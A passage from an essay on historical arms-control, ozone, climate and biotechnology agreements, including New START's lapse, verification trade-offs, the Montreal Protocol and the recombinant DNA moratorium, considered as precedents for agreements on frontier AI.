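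The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order: first a ban and the destruction of all bombs, then controls. Under the American plan, it would have had to open its territory and stop its own research while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm with no way to check what was happening in a closed country. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Soviet physicists, helped by spies in the Manhattan Project, tested their own bomb in August 1949. Stalin had probably decided to have one whatever the terms, so a better plan would probably have failed too.

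The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is much less ambitious. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep theirs, but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return gained a right to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep this promise. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. If enough material for one bomb goes missing, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium, inspectors aim to notice before anyone could turn it into a weapon.

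This method works only for material that a state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been working on a bomb, partly at undeclared sites. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it.

President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. In 2026 there are nine. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that other states did not rush to build bombs after North Korea left. The treaty is not the only reason so few states have nuclear weapons. American military protection gave countries such as West Germany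 and Japan less need for their own, and American pressure stopped secret programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The treaty's promise of disarmament has been less successful. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

### American and Russian nuclear limits

In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that he was under pressure to build missile defences and more missiles to get through Soviet defences. He warned that if both countries did this, they would face "colossal costs" without becoming much safer. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, credits this letter with starting the talks that led to the first agreements.

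| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Number of missile launchers, frozen for five years | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences, to two sites each (later one) | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Missile launchers and bombers, at first to 2,400 | Satellites | Never ratified; the United States stopped observing it in 1986 |
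| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, to zero | Satellites, data exchanges, inspections | The United States withdrew in 2019 after Russian violations |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Satellites, data exchanges, inspections | Expired in 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads | Nothing of its own | New START replaced it in 2011 |
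| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Satellites, data exchanges, inspections | Expired in February 2026 |

SALT I limited launchers because satellites could count missile silos and submarines. It did not limit warheads, and during the 1970s both sides fitted several to each missile, so their arsenals kept growing. The INF Treaty was the first under which they destroyed large numbers of weapons, eliminating 2,692 missiles. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 today. *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, credits a series of treaties with making these cuts easier, though the end of the Cold War probably contributed more. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without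 a treaty.

New START worked well for about a decade. It allowed 18 inspections a year and required the two countries to exchange data every six months, and both met its limits by 2018, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* It also capped deployed and spare launchers at a combined 800, which made it harder for either country to exceed the limits suddenly. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and the following year it suspended its participation in the treaty because of American support for Ukraine. The United States then withheld its own data.

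Russia still said that it would respect the limits, and it seems largely to have done so. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the American government detected no large-scale activity above the limits, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. American officials based this judgement on satellites and other intelligence, but without inspections they could no longer confirm that Russia was complying.

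In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification. President Donald Trump first called this a good idea and later said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires." The Kyiv Independent reports that he called New START "badly negotiated" and wanted a better agreement. He also wanted China to join, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) estimates that China has around 620 warheads. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

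No negotiations on a successor have followed. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Either country could expand its deployed arsenal quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of stored weapons onto bombers within days or weeks. It also estimates that both deployed arsenals could nearly double if each side used all its spare capacity, though it thinks an increase that large is very unlikely.

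### Biological and chemical weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought the weapons unreliable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling them, but it created no body to carry out inspections. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

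The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, helped the army develop weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn the scale of the programme until one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

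Even this did not lead to inspections. Coe and Vaynman quote a history of the programme by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who found that the United States gave up the chance to inspect Russian laboratories mainly to protect its own defensive research. In 2001 the United States also rejected a draft agreement on inspections after six years of talks. The convention remains in force without an inspectorate.

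Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, parties declare their chemical weapons and relevant factories, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watches the weapons being destroyed and inspects the factories. A state can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another state. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment if it finds another way to show that it is complying. No state used this right in the convention's first 25 years. The parties also restrict trade in some chemicals with non-members, as the Montreal Protocol does for substances that damage the ozone layer.

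The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents and have destroyed all of it. Russia, which had the largest stockpile at about 40,000 tonnes, finished in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. But some states kept undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, yet its government used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017. Russia has used chemical weapons to assassinate individuals, as Perkovich notes. These violations did not lead other states to take up chemical weapons.

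### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms races are expensive, so Coe and Vaynman reason that two rivals should both prefer an agreement that leaves them in the same relative position without the expense. The usual explanation for why they don't reach one is that each fears the other will cheat secretly. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because of the transparency-security trade-off, since what inspectors learn could help the other side win a war or an arms race.

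In the model, one state (the monitor) worries that another (the suspect) will arm. The results are similar if both can arm. In each round, the monitor can respond with force, sanctions or weapons of its own, or it can offer the suspect a share of whatever is in dispute. The suspect decides whether to admit inspectors, accept the offer and try to arm. An attempt to arm costs money and may fail. The monitor may discover a failed attempt, and is more likely to do so if it has inspectors in the country. Without an agreement, the suspect keeps inspectors out and tries to arm, and the monitor either tolerates this or spends money responding. An agreement saves both states money, and the monitor can use part of the saving to reward the suspect for not arming.

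The suspect will keep the agreement only if cheating would cost it more than it could gain. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, the condition is:

(chance that an attempt comes to light) × (value of the agreement) ≥ (chance that it succeeds) × (gain from being armed) − (cost of the attempt)

Suppose that the things in dispute are worth 100 in total. A conflict would leave the monitor with 60 and the suspect with 30 and destroy the other 10, so an agreement that avoids it is worth 10. An attempt to arm costs 1 and succeeds 10 percent of the time. Success would raise the suspect's payoff from a conflict from 30 to 80, so the expected gain from cheating is 10 percent of 50, minus 1, which is 4. Since the agreement is worth 10, an attempt has to become known at least 40 percent of the time to make cheating unprofitable. Successful attempts always become known in this model, so the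 monitor has to detect about a third of the failed ones. If attempts succeed 20 percent of the time, the gain from cheating is 9 and the monitor has to detect about 88 percent of the failures.

Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. If satellites and spies are good enough to meet it, the two states can reach a closed deal, which needs no inspectors. Otherwise they need an open deal, which uses inspectors and must also meet a security requirement. The suspect can always expel the inspectors and then try to arm, and in the first example this option is worth 34 to it (10 percent of 80, plus 90 percent of 30, minus 1). That leaves at most 66 of the 100 for the monitor. If the inspectors learn so much that the monitor could expect more than 66 from a conflict, no division will satisfy both states. When attempts to arm succeed 20 percent of the time, the suspect's option is worth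 39 and the monitor's maximum falls to 61. A state that can arm quickly therefore needs closer inspection, but the inspectors can safely learn less.

In the model, if inspections revealed only whether the suspect was complying, an agreement would always be possible, even when the weapon is decisive and the monitor is slow to respond. With perfect detection, a monitor whose rival cheats is no worse off than it would have been without an agreement. This result would be encouraging for AI, but it assumes that a state can make only a little progress between observations, and that a state that succeeds in arming reveals it at once to gain bargaining power. A developer that had made a breakthrough in AI might prefer to keep it secret and use it to make another.

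How severe the trade-off is depends on what inspectors have to look at and what else they would see there. Enriching uranium is slow and takes large plants, of which there are few. Making the uranium into a bomb is quicker and could happen at many military bases, where inspectors would also see much that is unrelated to the bomb. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but no monitoring of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a loophole, but Iran would probably not have signed without it, because the United States could have used what inspectors learned at the bases to choose bombing targets.

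### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Iraq had stopped its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, though it hoped to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors, and the United States took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman, using research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect his life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. The office responsible for concealing Iraq's weapons also ran his personal security. Almost all the obstructed visits were to sites connected with that office or to his palaces, and in captured recordings he and his officials discuss the danger from inspections.

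The evidence about Saddam's motives is good. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war if inspections had carried no such danger. That is harder to support, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and it isn't clear that any assurance about weapons would have satisfied the American government.

The interwar powers could limit battleships because they could watch one another's shipyards, but land and air forces were harder to monitor. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and conscription gave a country trained soldiers whom it could call up at short notice. Inspectors could have checked limits on these forces, as they did in Germany after the war, and even the French admitted that those inspections had worked. France insisted on inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain refused because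 inspectors would have seen how few weapons it had left. In 1925 Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and one British official feared that inspections would expose "the nakedness of the land" and show the French that this promise was worthless. The United States did not want inspections to show Japan how weak American defenses in the Philippines were.

The best Cold War evidence comes from the INF Treaty. The missiles it covered travelled on trucks and could move at night, so satellites could not count them. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections of any site at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then began to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States, including stealth aircraft and advanced radar. They nicknamed their own demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit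 a breakfast cereal factory, and the CIA wanted no inspections at all.

Part of the solution was technical. One Soviet factory produced both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed, and the two missiles had identical first stages. So American engineers built an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the missile's container. The images showed which missile was leaving without revealing much else about it. The Soviet side closely watched how much the images revealed, and later complained that they were a few centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

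The rest of the solution was political. Gorbachev's government concluded that the army opposed inspections mainly to hide its own disorder. At a meeting in 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that foreigners would "see all that shame" in the Soviet divisions in Europe, and the politicians overruled him. Coe and Vaynman reasonably count this as a reassessment of the trade-off, but it means that the trade-off depends partly on who is in power, so an obstacle that looks like a fixed property of a weapon may disappear under a new leader.

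Coe and Vaynman's comparison of two attempts to limit long-range weapons is less convincing. In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing numbers, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that they could not accept inspections either. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of SALT I in 1972 to the arrival of satellites that could count launchers. But the United States had been photographing Soviet bases from space since 1960, though its satellites had improved a great deal by 1972. A second reason, which Coe and Vaynman mention only in a footnote, is that the Soviet Union was far behind in missiles in 1964, so a freeze would have kept it behind. By 1972 it had caught up.

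The rivalries in the three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so an obstacle that appeared in all of them is important. But Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that both states are willing to bargain. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) looks at why rivals often do not start talking. The Cuban missile crisis frightened leaders into negotiating, and nothing comparable has happened since. If a government seems eager for an agreement, the other side may also ask for concessions elsewhere, for example over Ukraine. Weisiger's explanation fits the end of New START better than Coe and Vaynman's trade-off does, because Russia had offered to keep the limits without inspections and the United States still let them lapse.

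### Whether treaties can restrain enemies

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, David Trachtenberg (2025), a former American defence official, doubts that treaties can restrain enemies at all. He repeats the strategist Colin Gray's saying that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily reach an agreement with Britain or France but doesn't need one. In agreements with enemies, on this view, states give up only what they no longer want. The ABM Treaty fits this view well. American missile defences did not work reliably in 1972, when the treaty was signed, and the United States closed its one permitted site in 1976, a few months after completing it. When it wanted missile defences again, it left the treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention also fits, since the United States had already given up its weapons and the Soviet Union, which wanted them, ignored the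 ban. Some of the Chemical Weapons Convention's success fits too, because gas is of little use against troops with good protective equipment.

However, a state may want a weapon only because its rival has it. In 1921 the United States did not want a larger fleet for its own sake, but it would have built one if Britain and Japan had kept building. In an assurance game like this, an agreement can change what all three do. In hindsight, a successful agreement of this kind will always seem to have restrained something nobody wanted. The INF Treaty is harder to dismiss as a ban on unwanted weapons, because both sides had deployed their missiles recently and at great expense, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States.

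Trachtenberg's main argument is that Russia and China want to replace an international order that favours the United States, rather than preserve stability, and that their weapons are a means to that end. American officials hoped that the ABM Treaty would remove the Soviet Union's reason to build more missiles, but the largest Soviet build-up of weapons able to destroy American missiles came after the treaty. He recommends talking to Russia and China without negotiating limits. The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best evidence for his view, since Soviet leaders used a treaty as cover for gaining an advantage. Japan's decision to leave the naval treaties also supports it.

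The Soviet missile build-up is weaker evidence, because SALT I left both countries free to add warheads and the United States was adding them too. Rivals with different goals can also make an agreement, as long as each prefers it to what would happen otherwise. Maurer finds that governments have pursued disarmament, stability and advantage through the same treaties, and that the ABM Treaty served all three purposes at some point. The American negotiators of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty wanted an advantage over Japan, but the treaty still stopped the battleship race for over a decade.

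Cheating also seems to depend on how well the other side can check for it. The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons ban, which had no inspections, on an enormous scale. It complied much better with the INF Treaty while inspectors were at its missile factory. Those inspections ended in 2001, and Russia began testing a forbidden missile within about a decade. These are only a few cases, and Russian policy changed in other ways over the same period, but the cases fit Coe and Vaynman's model better than the idea that some states always cheat.

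Egel and Vaynman are more optimistic about agreements between hostile states. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty while the Soviet Union was violating two earlier agreements. It broke SALT II by developing a new missile and encrypting test data, and it broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, which it admitted in 1989 was illegal. Egel and Vaynman conclude that a government needs only to think that its rival benefits from an agreement too, and does not have to trust the rival or wait for better relations. Perkovich adds that restraint in weapons and better political relations can reinforce each other, so critics who say that good relations have to come first are only partly right.

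The INF Treaty is weaker evidence that rivals can agree to restraint than it first appears, because by 1987 Gorbachev wanted to end the Cold War and relations were improving fast. The naval treaties and SALT I are probably better examples, since the states that signed them went on preparing to fight each other. These treaties covered only large objects that each side could count from a distance. That narrow scope made agreement possible, but it also left the naval powers free to compete in cruisers and the superpowers free to compete in warheads.

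## What agreements on industrial products and scientific research achieved

Arms treaties limit weapons that governments own, but private companies build most advanced AI and sell it on the open market, so agreements on commercial products are a closer precedent. The most successful of these, the Montreal Protocol, has ended almost all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The climate treaties that followed it have achieved much less. Geneticists have also held back from experiments they were able to do, usually when few laws prohibited them.

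### The Montreal Protocol

General Motors' laboratories developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s as a cheap, non-toxic refrigerant. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic parts. By the mid-1970s the American company DuPont, which sold CFCs as Freon, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

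In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine there, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. Chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and in the meantime it lobbied against regulation. It lost the argument over spray cans. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, gave up CFC sprays in 1975, and other companies followed. The United States banned most of the remaining CFC sprays in 1978, but most European governments did not. DuPont learned from this that a producer is harmed when its own government regulates and others don't. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost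 an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the American action. They were also left with idle factories, and the price of CFCs did not rise in real terms for more than a decade.

DuPont's scientists had identified several substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s, but all were either too toxic or too expensive to compete. The company stopped funding this research in the early 1980s, when new estimates made the likely ozone loss look small. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. The following year DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and American regulators were again threatening to act. In September 1986 the company announced that it supported international limits. DuPont said in a position statement that neither the market nor regulation had given anyone a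 reason to commercialise the substitutes, and that with the right incentives companies could introduce them in about five years.

Maxwell and Briscoe think profit was a large part of the reason DuPont supported restrictions on CFCs. CFCs had become a commodity with thin margins. The substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much and were hard to make, so DuPont would face fewer competitors. But nobody would buy them while the cheaper CFCs were legal, and only governments could ban CFCs. Customers could afford the higher price because CFCs were a small part of the cost of their products. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or less than 4 percent.

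DuPont said it acted because of the science, and some evidence supports that too. In March 1988, shortly after a major scientific review, it concluded that the new treaty was too weak and decided to stop making the most damaging CFCs. Its CFC sales were worth $600 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. That was only about 2 percent of its revenue, so the company could afford to act on the science.

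The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required richer countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s, and gave poorer countries extra time. It could take effect only once at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no country had to start cutting while most of its competitors stayed out. The parties later replaced the halving with a complete phase-out and added more chemicals.

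| Chemicals | Main uses | Deadline, richer countries | Deadline, poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halons | Fire extinguishers | 1994 | 2010 |
| CFCs | Cooling, foam, sprays, cleaning | 1996 | 2010 |
| Methyl bromide | Killing pests in soil | 2005 | 2015 |
| HCFCs | Early substitutes for CFCs | 2020 | 2030 |
| HFCs | Later substitutes | 85 percent cut by 2036 | 80 to 85 percent cut by 2045 or 2047 |

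The deadlines allow for a few exceptions, such as servicing old equipment. In Kigali in 2016, the parties also agreed to cut HFCs, which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Unusually, a two-thirds majority can bring forward the deadline for a chemical the treaty already covers, and the new deadline binds every party without another round of ratification. The parties have never needed to outvote anyone. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, an official warned at a 2026 meeting that a vote on a committee seat would be the parties' first failure to reach consensus in 40 years.

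### Why joining paid

Countries outside the Montreal Protocol lost access to markets inside it. Under *Article 4* (Ozone Secretariat), each party had to ban CFC imports from states that had not joined, starting in January 1990. Later rules stopped parties from exporting CFCs to those states and from buying refrigerators and air conditioners containing CFCs from them. This removed the usual reward for staying out, which is taking over production that others have given up. South Korea, a large exporter of these appliances, joined in 1992. As more countries joined, the market outside shrank, so the penalty for staying out grew.

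Poorer countries also wanted money, and China and India refused to join until the richer parties agreed in 1990 to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2025 richer countries had pledged about $5.1 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund has approved more than 10,500 projects in 144 countries, including factory conversions and training for customs officers.

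In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion over many decades, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. The costs turned out roughly as the agency expected, according to Resources' *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*.

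The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concludes from these estimates that the Montreal Protocol did not solve a prisoner's dilemma, because cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States and some other countries whatever anyone else did. He notes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that many countries did act alone. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) instead describes ozone as a problem in which each state's cuts helped the world but left that state worse off. Both descriptions can be right for different countries. China and India had less to gain and more to lose than the United States, because people with pale skin are much more likely to get skin cancer from ultraviolet radiation and rich countries could more easily afford substitutes.

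The Montreal Protocol is weaker evidence for an agreement on AI than its record suggests. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have made most of the early cuts anyway. The treaty did more to bring in reluctant countries and to protect companies in willing countries from being undercut. A treaty on AI could do the same if at least one leading government came to believe that restraint was worthwhile even without its rivals, as in the most dangerous case of Roussel and colleagues' model.

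The Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs gave producers a windfall. When governments cap the supply of a product people need, its price rises, and the companies still allowed to sell it keep the difference. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*, EPA officials calculated that American quotas could add $7.2 billion to CFC makers' profits and worried that the companies would delay substitutes to prolong those profits. Congress took much of the windfall with a tax on CFCs that began in 1990. Limits on who may train frontier models could enrich leading AI companies in the same way, which might win their support but would also give them a reason to keep newcomers out.

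### What the protocol achieved

All 193 members of the United Nations have joined the Montreal Protocol. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The amount of these chemicals in the stratosphere peaked in the 1990s, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about the middle of the century. The parties began to limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) much later. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year.

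There has been cheating. In the 1990s smugglers brought thousands of tons of CFCs into the United States, and Russia missed the 1996 deadline. The most serious case came to light in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, had been rising for about five years, although every country had reported ending production. Scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal plants, and emissions soon fell.

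The gas was detected in the air over neighbouring countries, so no foreign inspector had to enter a Chinese factory. Monitoring the air this way largely avoids the trade-off between transparency and security, but it is slow and has gaps. Measurements of the greenhouse gas HFC-23, a by-product of making other chemicals, still do not match what countries report. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties encouraged one another to share data on HFC-23 voluntarily but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

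Funding for poorer countries is also falling. At the same meeting the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new. Their own technical panel had estimated that $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion was needed. Three years earlier they had agreed on nearly $1 billion, the largest amount so far according to IISD's *Ozone Cultivates Synergies to Tackle Environmental Challenges*.

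### The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 copied some features of the Montreal Protocol, including setting numerical limits for richer countries first. It required them to cut greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 percent below the 1990 level during 2008 to 2012. Poorer countries, including China, had no limits. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Before the negotiations finished, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that exempted poorer countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

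CFCs came from a few dozen factories, but greenhouse gases come from power stations, vehicles, farms and most of industry. Substitutes for coal and oil were expensive in 1997, and no company stood to profit from a ban the way DuPont had with CFCs. An influential estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer put the cost of the Kyoto Protocol to the United States at $325 billion and the benefit at $12 billion. Sunstein does not endorse any particular figures, and critics think such estimates left out much of the damage from climate change. But American officials of both parties believed the treaty was a bad deal.

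Sunstein points out that, given these numbers, complying looked unattractive to the United States even if it would have guaranteed that everyone else complied. Better verification would therefore not have helped. An agreement on AI would fail in the same way if a government thought the benefits of racing outweighed the risks that a mutual halt would remove.

The countries that accepted limits and stayed in the treaty met them, though nine had to buy credits for cuts made elsewhere. Much of the total reduction came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry in the early 1990s, before the treaty existed. Canada, which was on course to exceed its limit by a wide margin, announced in 2011 that it would leave. By leaving, it avoided the penalty for missing its target, which was a tougher target in the next period.

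Kyoto also had no trade ban like Montreal's, so production could move abroad. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found in 2012 that countries with Kyoto limits cut emissions at home by about 7 percent compared with similar countries without them. But they imported more goods made with fossil fuels, and the emissions caused by what they consumed hardly changed. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

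Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target. It is legally required to submit one and report on its progress, but not to achieve it. Nearly every country joined on these terms. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new pledges, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that governments failed to adopt at that month's climate conference. Countries can also leave easily. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes that the United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, and left again on 27 January 2026.

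In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026), the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, credits international cooperation with lowering expected warming from well over 4°C to about 2.6°C. The lower figure assumes that countries carry out all their current pledges. Some of the drop also comes from cheaper technology, for which cooperation was only partly responsible. Stiell reports that more than 90 percent of new renewable power projects now produce electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels do. As with CFCs, countries find it easier to promise cuts when they have something to switch to.

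Paying reluctant countries also cost much less for ozone than for climate change. The Multilateral Fund has cost about $5 billion in 35 years, while richer countries promised in 2024 to raise at least $300 billion a year by 2035 to help poorer ones with climate change. An agreement limited to the training of the most powerful AI models would cover a few companies, as the Montreal Protocol did, while one that tried to limit how businesses use AI would be more like the Kyoto Protocol.

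### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

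In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. The request had no legal force, but nobody is known to have ignored it. About 140 scientists, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with precautions. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required more secure laboratories, and many experiments required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists still ruled out a few of the most dangerous experiments.

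The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into guidelines in June 1976. Scientists with NIH grants had to follow them or risk losing their funding, a strong penalty in a field that depended on grants. Companies followed them voluntarily. Members of Congress proposed several bills to extend the rules to everyone, but none passed. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safe.

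Scientists gave up very little under the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. It lasted about seven months, covered only some experiments in a field of perhaps a few hundred people, and left them free to publish other work. Their reputations depended on colleagues who would have recognised a forbidden experiment if it was published. There was also almost no industry yet, as Genentech, the first company to make its name with the technique, was not founded until 1976.

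The rules came under more strain in 1977, when three groups were racing to make insulin in bacteria. Members of one, at the University of California in San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. They later said they had destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. A Harvard group wanted to use the human insulin gene, for which the guidelines required a maximum-security laboratory. In 1978 it flew to a British military laboratory to do the experiment, which failed. Genentech and its partners won the race that year with a gene they had assembled from chemicals. The guidelines did not cover synthetic genes, even though the resulting bacteria made the same hormone.

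A Soviet delegation attended Asilomar, but while the scientists there debated safety, the Soviet government was setting up a secret programme to use genetic engineering for weapons. The professional norm worked for scientists who wanted their colleagues' approval, but it did not restrain a government working in secret.

### Human cloning and heritable genome editing

After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, many governments banned the cloning of people. The Council of Europe adopted a binding ban in 1998, but only about half of its members have ratified it. France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty at the United Nations in 2001. Nearly every government opposed cloning to produce a child, but the United States and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for research, which Britain and several other countries wanted to allow. The negotiations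 ended in 2005 with a non-binding declaration. The United States still has no federal law against cloning a person, although some states do.

Nobody has shown that they have cloned a person, but cloning is a poor way to have a child. Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts, many cloned animals die young, and couples who cannot conceive usually have better options. Governments and doctors gave up something few people wanted, so the case provides little evidence of how well a norm against a technology would hold if people had strong reasons to break it.

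Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. It could eventually prevent some inherited diseases, which makes it tempting to use. A 1997 European convention prohibits it, but some countries, including Britain and Germany, never joined. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed. In a 2020 survey of national policies, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that none of the 96 countries with relevant rules explicitly allowed starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and 75 prohibited it, five of them with exceptions.

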